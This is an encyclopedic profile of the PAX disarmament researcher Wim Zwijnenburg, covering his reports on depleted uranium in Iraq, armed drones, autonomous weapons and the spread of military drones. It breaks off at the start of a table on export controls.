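# Wim Zwijnenburg: humanitarian disarmament work at the Dutch peace organisation PAX

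## Education, first years at PAX and the campaign on depleted uranium

Wim Zwijnenburg leads projects on humanitarian disarmament at PAX, a Dutch peace organisation in Utrecht. He researches weapons and what they leave behind, and presses governments to regulate both. His published work covers depleted uranium ammunition, the ethics of military drones and robots, the spread of armed drones, and the environmental damage of war. He began with depleted uranium, publishing a paper on it in 2009.

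PAX grew out of two Dutch peace movements, Pax Christi and the IKV (Interkerkelijk Vredesberaad, or Interchurch Peace Council). By 2019 it had one management and one supervisory board, to which each movement still appointed members (Asser Institute, 2019). The joint organisation published a report on Iraq as IKV Pax Christi in January 2013 and the sequel as PAX in June 2014, so it changed its name between those dates.

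Humanitarian disarmament is an approach to arms control that judges weapons by the harm they do to people, above all civilians, and seeks rules to prevent it. It relies on evidence of who was hurt, where, and how long after the fighting stopped, whereas Cold War arms control dealt mostly with the balance between rival states, measured by the number of missiles on each side. Its models are the treaties against anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which charities and willing governments pushed through without the largest military powers. Several people at PAX work in this field. Susi Snyder, for instance, worked there on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, as she recalled in the Wilson Center's *Interview with Susi Snyder* (2022).

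Zwijnenburg holds a master's degree in International Development Studies from Radboud University Nijmegen, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's profile of him. He also received a philosophy scholarship from the Thomas More Foundation, according to his profile at ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Neither profile gives dates for his studies. His job titles are also hard to date. ICRAC lists him as policy advisor on disarmament and security, and Peace Insight, a peacebuilding website, lists him as programme leader for security and disarmament. The body of the ICRAC profile already uses the title "Humanitarian Disarmament Project Leader". He still had that title in 2023 or later, because the Arab Reform Initiative's profile also uses it and mentions an award from that year. No interview in Dutch or English has turned up in which he explains how he came to disarmament,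 so this section relies on his dated publications to trace that path.

Zwijnenburg supported Control Arms, an international coalition that campaigned for the Arms Trade Treaty, the 2013 UN treaty that sets standards for international transfers of conventional weapons. Encompass, a European affairs magazine, lists the arms trade among his earlier subjects. None of these profiles describes his own tasks in the campaign, but his work on depleted uranium is much better documented.

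### How the ammunition works

Depleted uranium is what remains after enrichment has removed much of the isotope uranium-235 from natural uranium. Armies wanted it because it is 1.7 times as dense as lead and was cheap, as the nuclear industry had built up large stocks. *In a State of Uncertainty* (2013), Zwijnenburg's first full report on Iraq, describes what happens when a tank fires a depleted uranium round. A dart about a yard long pierces the armour by speed and mass alone. Tiny pieces shear off on the way through, catch fire and flash around the crew compartment.

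A 120 mm tank round holds up to 4.64 kg of depleted uranium. The 30 mm rounds of the A-10, an American ground-attack aircraft, hold only 302 grams each, but its cannon can fire 3,900 of them a minute. Most miss and end up in soil or walls.

Burning depleted uranium leaves a fine dust in and around the target. People can breathe it in, swallow it or get it into a wound. Inside the body, it is chemically toxic, like other heavy metals, and gives off alpha radiation, which can damage DNA at close range. After the fighting, people who climb into wrecks are the most likely to be exposed to the dust. In Iraq, these were scrap collectors and children. Rounds left in the ground corrode slowly, and the uranium may reach groundwater.

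### A dispute with the Dutch government

IKV Pax Christi was arguing with the Dutch government about depleted uranium before Zwijnenburg published anything on the subject. In 2007 the Netherlands was one of five states that voted against a UN resolution calling for research into the risks. The following May, IKV Pax Christi and others (2008) wrote to the state secretary for defence, Jack de Vries, who had cited reports from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, to argue that the chance of serious illness was negligible. The campaigners answered that newer research had superseded those reports. They cited twenty peer-reviewed papers, most of them from a Pentagon research institute, as evidence that cells exposed to depleted uranium could become tumour-producing. They admitted that nobody had the epidemiological data to establish a causal link in people. They therefore asked the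 government to reverse the burden of proof and to argue within the EU and NATO for a moratorium until the data existed. The letter was signed by the organisation's director, Jan Gruiters, and not by Zwijnenburg.

In 2009, Zwijnenburg and his colleague Miriam Struyk published *Verarmd uranium*, a 20-page paper whose title means "Depleted uranium: time for clarity". They asked the Dutch government to adopt a moratorium on uranium weapons and to promote more field and laboratory research into the effects on health and the environment. The government had already shifted its position on research. In 2008, the Netherlands voted for a second UN resolution, which asked UN agencies to update their studies.

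That account of the 2008 vote comes from Doug Weir, who coordinated the International Coalition to Ban Uranium Weapons (ICBUW), one of the signatories of the letter to De Vries. ICBUW's founders launched it after seeing, by 2003, what the landmine campaign could achieve, and they wanted a treaty against uranium in all non-nuclear weapons. In *Interview with Doug Weir*, published by the Catalan peace institute ICIP, Weir listed the results so far: the UN resolutions, a European Parliament call for an EU-wide moratorium, backed by 94% of its members, and a national ban in Belgium. No treaty followed, but support for the UN resolutions, which are not binding, kept growing. By PAX's count, a similar resolution in 2012 won 155 votes, with only the United States, Britain, France and Israel against.

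### Two reports from Iraq

The campaign needed evidence from Iraq, where American and British forces had fired more depleted uranium than anyone had fired anywhere else. Zwijnenburg made three trips there for the 2013 report and spoke with ministry officials, doctors, deminers and people living near contaminated sites. He then tried to work out where the uranium had been fired. The United States would not publish coordinates and claimed to have recorded none during the 1991 war, which he found hard to believe of a modern air force. Britain had released the locations of 51 firing points around Basrah. Zwijnenburg calculated that, at one tank round per point, these would account for 229.5 kg of the 870 kg that Britain said it had fired in 2003. He drew the rest of his map from UN sampling, Iraqi research, military histories and the accounts of reporters who had travelled with the troops.

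His headline figure for the two wars, which he calls conservative, is 440,000 kg. The amounts in his tables add up to about 402,000 kg, and the 1991 part covers Kuwait and north-eastern Saudi Arabia as well as Iraq. But the tables give no amounts for some US Marine Corps and Navy weapons, and an expert at the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) told him the true total might be 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes. Nobody outside the armed forces involved could say which figure was closer.

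Iraq's Radiation Protection Centre knew of 300 to 365 contaminated sites, most of them near Basrah. One of its officials estimated that cleaning a site would cost $100,000 to $150,000, and Zwijnenburg used this to calculate a national total of $30 million to $45 million. This total is rough because a "site" could be a single tank or a whole scrapyard.

The most politically significant finding was that US forces had fired depleted uranium at targets other than armour, although the US position was that the ammunition existed to destroy armour. The cases Zwijnenburg collected included an A-10 attack on the Ministry of Planning in Baghdad, which a television crew filmed, and a Bradley fighting vehicle that fired on a pick-up truck near Nasiriyah.

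Better evidence on this point came from the Dutch defence ministry. For *Laid to Waste* (2014), Zwijnenburg returned to Iraq in November 2013 and January 2014 and used freedom of information requests in the Netherlands and Britain. The ministry released a list of American strikes in the area where Dutch troops had served. It gives coordinates, ammunition types and targets, which include trucks, a building and, in at least two entries, troops. In 1975 lawyers for the US Air Force had advised against using this ammunition solely against personnel if other weapons were available. Zwijnenburg concluded that this advice had largely not been followed. The list supports him on where the rounds went, but less clearly on what the pilots intended, because A-10s carried a fixed mix of explosive and uranium rounds and pilots could not switch between them in flight. The list is also a small sample, covering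 some 9,520 of the more than 300,000 rounds of that calibre fired in 2003.

Most of *Laid to Waste* deals with scrap metal. In the village of Abu Flus, near Basrah, the environment ministry measured high radiation at a scrap site in 2004 and told people to keep away. Nobody fenced the site, and children played there until the ministry removed the wrecks and the top 50 cm of soil in 2013. One father whose son had fallen ill received about $440 in compensation, though Zwijnenburg writes that it is difficult to say whether the illness was related to the site. Elsewhere, contaminated tanks had gone to a steelworks or across the border to Jordan.

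Zwijnenburg makes much the same demands in both reports. States that used the ammunition should publish where they fired it, how much they fired, what they fired it at and any clean-up they did afterwards. Other governments should pay for equipment and training in Iraq, and the Iraqi authorities should move contaminated scrap out of populated areas and monitor the health of people nearby. The United States and Britain said little in reply. Before the 2003 invasion a Pentagon official, Michael Kilpatrick, had said the United States would go on using the munition against armour. Neither country accepted a duty to clean up, and no treaty imposes one. Zwijnenburg contrasted this with cluster munitions, for which the United States handed over strike data in Iraq and funded clearance, although it had not joined the ban.

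Both are campaign documents. Weir edited them, and the Norwegian foreign ministry, which also funded ICBUW's research, paid for them. But Zwijnenburg also reports results that are awkward for the campaign. At a former scrap site in Basrah's Hamdan district, he measured nothing above normal with his own Geiger counter. Deminers told him that the main problem with depleted uranium was perception.

### Precaution and the low-risk findings

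Several scientific bodies had studied the health risk and judged it small. The World Health Organization (WHO) in 2001 and the Royal Society in 2002 said that high doses over a long period might cause lung cancer or leukaemia, but rated the risk from small, brief exposures as low. UNEP later sampled sites around Basrah and found traces of depleted uranium at most of them, with radiation levels below 100 microsieverts a year, a tenth of the usual limit for the public. The International Atomic Energy Agency used UNEP's measurements in *Radiological Conditions in Selected Areas of Southern Iraq* (2010), its study of four areas. According to Truthout's *Depleted Uranium Contamination Is Still Spreading in Iraq*, the agency's experts saw no significant radiation risk to civilians who came across residues or breathed in dust. The experts warned, however, that people who entered wrecked vehicles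 could receive higher doses.

Doctors in Fallujah and Basrah had also reported birth defects. In 2013 the WHO and the Iraqi health ministry published a household survey that found "no clear evidence" of an unusually high rate. Reviewers consulted by *The Lancet* objected that the survey had left out hospital records from the places where doctors had raised concerns. The survey was not designed to test for a link with uranium.

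Zwijnenburg responds with an argument from precaution. Laboratory studies show that depleted uranium can damage DNA and cause leukaemia in mice. Nobody has followed exposed civilians over the long term, and doing so in Iraq would be very hard because medical records are incomplete, people have moved, and researchers cannot compare contaminated districts with clean ones without firing coordinates. The lack of evidence therefore does little to show whether depleted uranium is safe, and it exists partly because a user of the weapon withholds data. Until someone can fill the gap, he argues, authorities should treat every exposure as a risk to manage and assess each site separately.

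He also used the armies' own safety instructions to make his case. For *Hazard Aware*, a 2012 report for IKV Pax Christi, he studied military field manuals on depleted uranium. Soldiers had instructions to wear masks, cover their skin, stay upwind of burning vehicles and limit their time near wrecks, while Iraqi scrap collectors had neither masks nor such instructions. Weir, speaking for the coalition, compared the metal with asbestos, which causes illness many years after exposure, and accused the WHO of taking a position that was "political rather than scientific".

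The case for precaution with wrecks and scrapyards is strong and barely depends on the disputed science. Although the atomic energy agency estimated a low risk to the general population, it advised against melting down contaminated vehicles in ordinary plants and wanted them treated as low-level radioactive waste. Someone who accepts the agency's estimate can still agree with nearly everything Zwijnenburg asks for at Abu Flus.

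The lack of epidemiological evidence is not enough to justify a ban. A defender of the ammunition can concede that gap and still point out that the levels UNEP measured were low, and that money spent on a small radiation risk could be spent on landmines instead. Zwijnenburg replies that nobody has established a safe threshold for uranium inside the body. This reply is weaker than it looks, because radiation protection generally assumes that any dose carries some risk and then asks whether the benefit justifies it. He makes a stronger argument in *Laid to Waste*, that the civilians who live with the residue get none of the benefit. This objection is moral as much as medical, and a low dose estimate does not answer it.

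The 2013 report is uneven on cancer. Its summary opens with the statement that research increasingly supports a possible link between the ammunition and the rise in illness, but the health chapter is more careful. Doctors in Basrah had recorded a breast cancer rate almost three times that of 1995, along with increases in most other cancers. They attributed the increases to better diagnosis, changed habits and many kinds of pollution, and considered depleted uranium only a risk factor worth studying. The overall cancer rate was still below that of neighbouring countries. Zwijnenburg dismissed comparisons with "100 Chernobyl accidents" as having no scientific basis.

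Some of the missing location data was eventually released by accident. PAX and ICBUW's *Targets of opportunity* uses these records, which cover 1,116 A-10 sorties in March and April 2003 and allowed researchers for the first time to reconstruct where the aircraft had fired, at what, and how many rounds they had used. The records also cast doubt on the A-10's share in Zwijnenburg's 2013 table, which is about 80% of the depleted uranium fired in that war. PAX and ICBUW put it at just over 45% of 116,000 kg, practically the same total as in the table. The sortie records made it at least conceivable to compare contaminated and clean districts, but the medical records needed for this were as incomplete as before.

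## The 2011 report on drones and robots, and his view of autonomous weapons

In the spring of 2011 the Dutch government decided to spend €100 million on four long-endurance surveillance drones, during a round of defence cuts. Leaked American embassy cables suggested that the defence ministry was interested in a type that can carry weapons. The ministry declined to comment. That May, Oudes and Zwijnenburg (2011) asked in *Does Unmanned Make Unacceptable?* whether drones and military robots make civilians in war zones safer. Zwijnenburg and Cor Oudes, his colleague at IKV Pax Christi, wanted a debate before the Netherlands bought anything it could arm. As far as they knew, only the United States, Britain and Israel were using armed drones at the time.

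Unlike the Iraq reports, this was mostly a desk study. The two worked from press reports, think-tank papers, military documents and a few books, above all Peter Singer's *Wired for War*. They added short accounts from IKV Pax Christi staff and partners who knew Gaza and Pakistan.

### A test of civilian safety

The report starts from the principle that armed action must contribute to human security, meaning the safety of people and not only of states. Drones and robots plainly protect the soldiers who use them, and the report examines whether they also benefit civilians.

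Robots that dismantle roadside bombs save lives, and Oudes and Zwijnenburg cite figures showing that the number in use rose from 150 in 2004 to 12,000 in 2008. A drone can circle for hours, helping a commander see where civilians are and aim better or call off an attack. But drone images can also mislead. In Afghanistan in 2010, American helicopters fired on several cars after analysts, relying partly on drone images, mistook the civilian passengers, including women and children, for Taliban fighters. The mistake was later blamed on an excess of information. Oudes and Zwijnenburg therefore accept surveillance drones only alongside other sources, and with enough people to interpret the images.

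Drones also frighten the people below. Nobody on the ground can tell whether a drone is armed, so to civilians the sound of a large one means a rocket may strike at any moment. Ali Abu Shahla, a partner of the organisation in Gaza, said people had got used to drones but never knew whether the car in front of them was a target. Evert-Jan Grit, of its Middle East team, felt fear and apprehension himself, but the local people he met complained mainly about their television reception. These few impressions do not show how common or lasting the fear was. The report uses them for a more modest argument, that commanders should take the fear into account before they send a drone.

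They also argue that machines cannot replace soldiers on the ground. Citing the American think tank RAND, they write that civilians need enough soldiers and police officers among them, and that a drone can support these forces but cannot keep order. A government that puts civilians first must therefore accept risks to its own troops. In their view, Western governments had become unwilling to do so. In Kosovo, for instance, NATO had forbidden its pilots to fly below 15,000 feet.

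This is convincing for a mission meant to protect a population. It matters less when the choice is between a drone and a crewed jet, since neither puts anyone on the ground. For many of the American drone strikes in Pakistan, the alternative may have been no air strike at all. Marjan Lucas, who ran the organisation's programme there, had heard from officials in private that Pakistan tolerated the strikes because the aircraft had no crew, and that it would never have let crewed aircraft in. If they were right, this supports the authors' worry that drones make force easier to use.

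### The warning from guided bombs

Supporters of armed drones say that their precision spares civilians. Oudes and Zwijnenburg answer with the history of laser-guided bombs, which in their account replaced unguided ones during the 1991 Gulf War. Because the new bombs were far more accurate, commanders began to attack targets close to civilians that they would previously have left alone. Greater accuracy did not correct faulty intelligence, so bombs could still be aimed at the wrong house. The total number of dead may therefore rise even if each bomb endangers fewer bystanders. They suspect that drones could have the same effect, but they give no casualty figures to show that guided bombs increased deaths.

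Human Rights Watch had a different emphasis when it investigated Israeli drone strikes in Gaza in December 2008 and January 2009. As Oudes and Zwijnenburg report, it described at length the advantages of drones over jets and helicopters, criticised the Israeli army for failing to use those advantages, and did not object to drones in principle. It argued that accuracy increases the user's responsibility, because an army with a precise weapon cannot blame the weapon when civilians die. This is compatible with Oudes and Zwijnenburg's position, since they were predicting what armies would do with drones, while Human Rights Watch was describing what a careful army could do.

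Only casualty data could settle that, and the data were poor. For Pakistan, one American think tank estimated that a third of the dead were civilians, while a Pakistani source claimed that fifty civilians died for every militant. The report acknowledged that nobody had shown whether drones killed more or fewer civilians than crewed aircraft would have. So it could not reach a verdict on armed drones by its own test, and it asked the states that flew them to publish their casualty figures.

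Zwijnenburg kept disputing the claim that drones are precise. Researchers at Utrecht University name him among the specialists who backed them on this in the Dutch press. Their evidence includes a count by the human rights group Reprieve, which found that the United States killed 1,147 people between 2002 and 2014 while targeting 41. The figure is damning for a weapon sold as precise, but it does not separate civilians from fighters or compare drones with crewed aircraft.

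The 2011 report concludes that a first assessment of armed or autonomous robots leaves "negative feelings". It does not call for a ban on armed drones, but it condemns extrajudicial killings as morally unacceptable. It also calls for legal and ethical checks on new weapons before anyone uses them and insists that humans stay in control.

### Who answers for a machine

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In 2011 Oudes and Zwijnenburg thought complete autonomy was still far off, and the US Air Force assumed it would have autonomous armed aircraft in operation by 2047. Oudes and Zwijnenburg could already see why armies wanted such weapons, which need fewer operators, react faster than people, and keep working when the radio signal fails.

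Their main objection concerns responsibility. The law of war largely depends on being able to hold someone responsible for the violence. They ask whether the manufacturer, the programmers, or nobody in particular would be responsible if an autonomous drone killed civilians. They leave out an obvious candidate, the commander who sent it. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that it cannot recognise civilians has made a reckless choice, which a court could judge like any other. The objection is stronger for a weapon that usually works and then fails in a way nobody foresaw, because everyone involved may have acted reasonably, leaving no one to hold responsible for the deaths.

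Oudes and Zwijnenburg also argue that machines cannot make the judgements that war requires. They ask whether an army may attack an anti-aircraft gun on the roof of a school, or an enemy unit that has taken cover in a busy marketplace. The law requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and no formula can do this for them. They write that autonomous systems cannot respect human dignity in such situations because the systems run on binary code, and so "seem unsuitable" for war zones.

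The report's point about binary code is weak, because all software runs on binary code, including software that estimates probabilities and handles ambiguous cases. The code by itself does little to show which judgements a machine can make. The example of a computer that cannot tell an apple from a tomato, borrowed from Singer, is also outdated, since image recognition has improved enormously. The example of a child carrying a grenade launcher is stronger. A soldier might calm the child and talk him into handing it over. The report cites a Dutch army officer who similarly argued, in a presentation on ground robots, that robots cannot measure out the force they use or deal with people. Better sensors do not remove that difficulty, because the soldier can also choose not to fight.

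### The grey area, then and now

Most weapons fall somewhere between fully manual and fully autonomous, a range Oudes and Zwijnenburg call a grey area. Many drones fly long distances on autopilot, but an operator can take over at any time. The Dutch navy's Goalkeeper, a ship-mounted gun, shoots down incoming projectiles by itself because people are too slow and inaccurate to do it. American and British forces used similar systems to protect bases in Iraq.

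Such systems have killed people by mistake. In 2007 an automated gun killed nine people and wounded 14 while South African soldiers were testing it. The report attributes the deaths to an error but does not specify what kind, so the case shows that automation can malfunction, but not that a machine misjudged a target. A case closer to the report's concern is the Iranian passenger plane that an American warship shot down in 1988. Some accounts say the crew mistook it for a fighter because of software that helped them tell friend from foe. People fired, but they relied on information from a machine. The report adds that nobody ever gave a conclusive explanation.

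They argue from these cases that armies must think about the limits of automation. In their conclusion they go further and say that decisions may never be left to computers or to computer-generated data. Taken literally, this would rule out Goalkeeper, although they accept that it makes sailors safer. A distinction between firing at missiles and firing at people would resolve the conflict, but they do not make one.

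Later research supports their instinct that human control can fail while a human is still present. *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, an E-International Relations book chapter that cites the 2011 report on another point, describes how an American Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 after the system mistook it for an Iraqi missile. The crew controlled only the decision to launch and had no independent information to make them doubt the system. The chapter also cites a count of at least 154 weapon systems in which automated functions support targeting.

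In Ukraine, small attack drones now fall into the grey area. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, David Kirichenko describes how Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, orders a strike on a vehicle about 20 km away. The radio link is unreliable, but the software stays locked on the vehicle and the drone dives. A person has chosen the target, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon in the strict sense. But Volkov warns that trees confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators have to double-check its locks. Oudes and Zwijnenburg would recognise the problem that operators need a working link to check a lock from a distance, while the software is most useful when the link is bad.

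Other drones reportedly go further. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone did so, although it relied on a map that a human had drawn. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), a Russian drone chose its own target on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. DroneXL is a trade site, and its claim needs caution because a computer recovered from a wreck is better evidence of what a drone could do than of what it did that day. If the account is right, the question of who is responsible when a machine kills applies to these three deaths.

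### Whether to ban autonomous weapons

Major Kathleen McKendrick of the British Army argued against a ban in the World Economic Forum's 2018 piece *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer*. She pointed out that states could not agree on which capability worried them. A machine gun with a heat sensor, an operator swamped with data and a drone crew that feels detached from its decisions all involve a loss of control, but they are different problems. She argued that well-designed automation under human control can help soldiers obey the law, and that a truly unpredictable machine could not lawfully fight, because only a moral agent can judge whether harm to civilians is excessive. In her view, existing law therefore already prohibits such a machine, and no sensible commander would want it.

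McKendrick and the Dutch authors both hold that a machine cannot weigh civilian lives against military advantage, but only McKendrick infers from this that current law is enough. The Patriot case is hard to reconcile with her view, because an army with legal reviews and trained crews still fielded a system whose operators could not meaningfully question it. E-International Relations argues from such cases that armies come to accept weak human control by using the weapons, without debating it, and that this makes it harder to agree on a stricter rule later.

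That reply refutes the claim that existing safeguards are sufficient, but it does not show that a ban on fully autonomous weapons would work. Patriot had a human in the loop, so such a ban would not have covered it. Rules on what operators must know and how much time they must have before they fire would address the 1988 and 2003 shootings more directly. They would also fit the 2011 report's most durable idea, that automation needs limits well before it is complete.

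Zwijnenburg's colleagues at PAX took up the campaign for a ban. Miriam Struyk, who had written the foreword to the 2011 report, sat on the board of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. Struyk and Ekelhof (2013), in *Robotisering van het leger een reëel gevaar*, called experiments with fully autonomous weapons a dangerous development. Clingendael Spectator's undated author profile of Daan Kayser lists him as PAX's project leader for autonomous weapons. Its profile of Zwijnenburg gives his field as humanitarian disarmament and names him as coordinator of the European Forum on Armed Drones, a network of civil society organisations. PAX's record on killer robots should therefore be credited largely to his colleagues.

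In 2013 IKV Pax Christi also pressed the government on the subject, writing to the foreign minister about a UN report on fully autonomous weapons. Records of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, list his reply of 19 September. A 2013 cabinet paper sent to the Tweede Kamer set out proposals on such weapons, including a halt to their transfer, acquisition and use until an international framework existed. The cabinet wrote that it understood the concern.

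Zwijnenburg's own link to the idea of a ban is his membership of ICRAC, which dates from 2009 and was a founding member of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. The committee lists him as an ordinary member, not as a leader or independent advisor. ICRAC's mission statement, endorsed by all its members, calls for urgent talks on arms control for military robots. It proposes that those talks consider prohibiting armed autonomous systems, and it states that machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people. This goes beyond the 2011 report, which called for debate and human control. However, the statement is a collective text, and his listing as a member is not evidence that he has led or shaped the committee's work. His ICRAC profile gives "Drone and Robot Warfare" as one of his four areas of expertise, alongside depleted uranium, Dutch weapons exports and the Arms Trade Treaty.

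### "No, unless": the position on armed drones

Zwijnenburg had a more direct role in the work on armed drones. In 2012 Pax Christi International, the Catholic peace movement, had called for a ban on using drones as weapons. IKV Pax Christi's *Armed & Dangerous* (2013) took a softer position, opposing the use of armed drones on moral, legal, political and military grounds but allowing for exceptions. PAX summarises this position as "No, unless…". ICRAC names Zwijnenburg as the paper's author, but the subtitle presents it as the organisation's position, so it is safest to read it as PAX policy that he drafted.

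In January 2014 the government invited more than thirty people from charities, universities and research institutes, including PAX, to discuss armed drones in The Hague. Frans Timmermans, the foreign minister, sent parliament the official record, *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Timmermans, 2014), which does not attribute views to individual organisations. It includes the worry that greater precision could lead to more frequent use of lethal force, the same argument the 2011 report made about guided bombs. The defence side saw precision as an advantage because it would limit harm to bystanders. Most of those present seemed to think that existing law was adequate and that states should obey it better. Timmermans said that governments might have read the rules too broadly since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and promised to seek an international debate.

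PAX tried to turn that promise into commitments. PAX's *Policy brief Bewapende Drones* (2014), dated 15 April, with Zwijnenburg as the contact, went to members of parliament eight days before they were due to question Timmermans. The government now planned to buy four unarmed Reapers, and PAX thought it very likely that they would be armed before long. It asked that the Netherlands neither buy nor use armed drones, or drones that it could arm later, unless it met these conditions:

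- Parliament must have a right of consent before the government arms a drone or buys an armed one.
- Information about a target must be conclusive and must include a check on the ground, not only intercepted signals.
- Armed drones must have a clear role within a wider mission and must never operate as a stand-alone weapon, so that civilians do not live under their constant presence.

The last two carry over the 2011 arguments about fear and about soldiers on the ground. PAX demanded a ground check in response to reports that the United States had picked targets from telephone signals alone. This demand is the hardest to meet, because governments most want to use armed drones where they have nobody on the ground. A strict reading would keep Dutch drones out of many of those places.

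Citing the newspaper *NRC*, PAX also wrote that the United States had used Dutch intelligence for its drone strikes in Somalia. It asked for the two Dutch intelligence services to stop sharing information with the United States for as long as this could happen again. It also asked the minister to seek a common EU position on armed drones and to get states to reaffirm the existing law of war, which was close to what the January meeting had favoured.

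The brief does not mention autonomous weapons. The closest it comes is asking the defence ministry to publish a roadmap of the role it foresaw for armed drones and other uncrewed systems. PAX wanted parliament and the public to see where military robotics was heading while they could still influence its direction. The only such document the ministry had released was from 2009 and covered ground robots. Finally, the brief asks for a review of whether export controls and arms treaties could keep drone technology away from states and armed groups likely to misuse it.

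## Tracking the spread of armed drones and pressing for international rules

That last request became the main subject of Zwijnenburg's drone work. In 2011 he and Oudes had lacked the casualty data to judge armed drones. From 2015 PAX gathered evidence on who was building drones, who was buying them and what the buyers did with them, all of which was easier to observe. PAX's *Unmanned & Uncontrolled* (2015) found that export rules were failing to keep up with the trade in both military and civilian models. PAX wrote that over 80 countries already had drones in their arsenals and that a small number had used armed ones in conflict zones.

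### The new producers

In *Unmanned Ambitions*, Zwijnenburg and Postma (2018) studied emerging drone producers, such as Turkey, Iran, Pakistan and Ukraine, rather than the three dominant ones, the United States, Israel and China. They found 21 states making more than 60 types of military drone in the middle and lower parts of the market. These drones do not depend on complex satellite systems, but they can find targets and sometimes strike them. Zwijnenburg and Postma counted over 90 states with military drones, including 24 with armed ones.

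Zwijnenburg and his co-author, Foeke Postma, worked from press reports, market studies and manufacturers' specifications, and went to the big arms fairs. This is a good way to see where the industry is heading, but it can overstate what armies own, because manufacturers exhibit drones that are still in development. Zwijnenburg and Postma concede that some advanced systems may never be used. They also say their list is far from exhaustive, so the count could be too high or too low.

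The report asks who will develop "the AK-47 version of the drone", one that is cheap, easy to make and simple to fly. One candidate is Iran's Shahed 136, which the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS, 2026) calls a widely copied model for long-range drones that destroy themselves in the attack. It only partly fits that description, because armed groups have usually needed a state's help to build a drone that large. A hobby quadcopter carrying a grenade is closer to the AK-47, since almost anyone can buy the quadcopter.

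Later counts are higher but hard to compare because they use different measures. *Informal roundtable meeting on military drones in Africa* (Muñoz, Pol and Zwijnenburg, 2023) puts the number of states operating armed drones at nearly 30. Swissinfo has since reported that nearly 50 countries deploy drones in conflict.

### Evidence from the wars

After studying drone producers, Zwijnenburg worked with Alies Jansen on *Violent Skies* (2020), which lists the drones flown in the wars in Yemen and eastern Ukraine. Using open-source investigation, meaning research from publicly available material, they found at least 40 types from 12 countries. The warring sides used them to film propaganda, scout, direct artillery and attack. The Qasef-1, a drone used by Yemen's Houthi rebels, strongly resembles an Iranian model. Zwijnenburg and Jansen suspected that its makers had used material from Iran and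 China, which would mean that a state can arm a group without supplying finished aircraft.

*Violent Skies* also has better evidence on fear than the 2011 report, which gave only a few impressions. It cites fieldwork in Yemen in which an overwhelming majority of the adults questioned had symptoms of post-traumatic stress that the researchers attributed to drones. However, the effect of drones is hard to separate from that of the surrounding war.

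PAX then applied the same approach to Syria and Iraq. According to L'Orient Today's *Syria provides drone lab for warring parties*, PAX's study *A Laboratory of Drone Warfare* counted more than 60 Turkish drone strikes on Kurdish-held areas of northern Syria between January and September 2022. It also found that explosive drones from Iran, Russia and the United States had been used in Syria before they played a larger role in Ukraine.

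PAX's *Between terror strikes and targeted killings* (2023) describes how, over a decade in Iraq, other armed groups and state forces copied Islamic State, which had spent millions on turning commercial drones into weapons. In 2021 attackers used such drones to bomb the Baghdad home of the prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi (PAX's summary calls him the president). Turkey became the leading user of armed drones for what PAX calls extrajudicial killings in Iraq. Dozens of its strikes hit cars, houses and medical facilities in or near populated areas, frequently killing civilians.

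Zwijnenburg presented the Iraq study at the UN, but PAX's summary names no author, and no source names him as an author of the Syria study, so both are best credited to PAX. He had earlier said in an AFP report carried by The Express Tribune that many strikes in northern Iraq hit thinly populated areas, so little information comes out. Any count based on public reports will therefore probably miss some strikes.

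Zwijnenburg co-wrote *Remote Horizons* (Kurpershoek, Muñoz Valdez and Zwijnenburg, 2021), which examined military drones across Africa. PAX's *Use of military drones in Africa sharply increases* (2021) gives its main finding, that African and foreign states had taken part in drone operations in at least 20 countries over 14 years, with few rules to govern them. It also mentions a French attack on a wedding party in Mali that killed 16 civilians and three armed men, according to a UN report. A French drone had gathered information beforehand, so a count of drone strikes alone would miss the drone's role in cases like this.

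Zwijnenburg was one of the expert reviewers of *The Use of Uncrewed Aerial Systems by Non-State Armed Groups* (Morais Figueiredo, 2024), a study of Africa for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

### What a satellite image can prove

East Oweinat is a remote airstrip in south-western Egypt, about 60 km from Sudan. In early 2026 Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post, that large Turkish combat drones were stationed there. Sudan's army had been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) since April 2023. Egypt backed the army but had mostly kept out of the fighting.

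Two military experts studied images that the satellite company Vantor had taken on three dates between September and January. They recognised the Bayraktar Akinci, an armed drone that can stay in the air for 24 hours, by its distinctive body and wings. The number of drones was harder to determine because each Vantor image clearly shows only one. Jeremy Binnie of Janes, a defence intelligence company, found what were "almost certainly" two in a Planet Labs image from 28 December.

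Zwijnenburg pointed to support equipment and loading material near the drones, and to the different places where they had been parked, as signs that they were in use.

In *Akinci UAV deployed to southern Egypt airbase*, Binnie worked out when the drones had arrived. A probable satellite antenna and a possible ground-control station appeared between 17 and 21 July 2025, and the first Akinci was visible on 3 August. On 21 July, a transport plane of a type Egypt does not fly was at the base. That day, a Turkish air force plane of the same type had left the area where Baykar, the Akinci's maker, has a main plant, and had switched off its transponder on the way to the base.

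This evidence strongly suggests that Akincis were at East Oweinat and that somebody was operating them. It does not show who flew them, what they attacked or whether they crossed the border, since loading equipment would also be consistent with patrols over Egypt. Reuters could not verify the RSF's claim that it shot down at least seven Akincis, or establish where or when RSF fighters had filmed wreckage that looked like one.

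The link between the drones and strikes depended on more than satellite images. A Western diplomat told Reuters that Turkish officials had privately confirmed a recent delivery of drones for the war effort. Orwongo (2026) reports in *Egypt used drones against RSF in Sudan, report shows* that *The New York Times* combined satellite images with flight logs, field videos and interviews with American, European and Arab officials, and concluded that the drones had hit RSF convoys and fighters inside Sudan. Zwijnenburg's contribution to the Reuters story was to infer that the drones were active, which the images support.

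### Where export controls stop

In *Violent Skies*, Zwijnenburg and Jansen review several sets of rules that already apply to drone sales. Muñoz and colleagues complain that none of the three main international regimes has worldwide membership.

| Rules | What they cover | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
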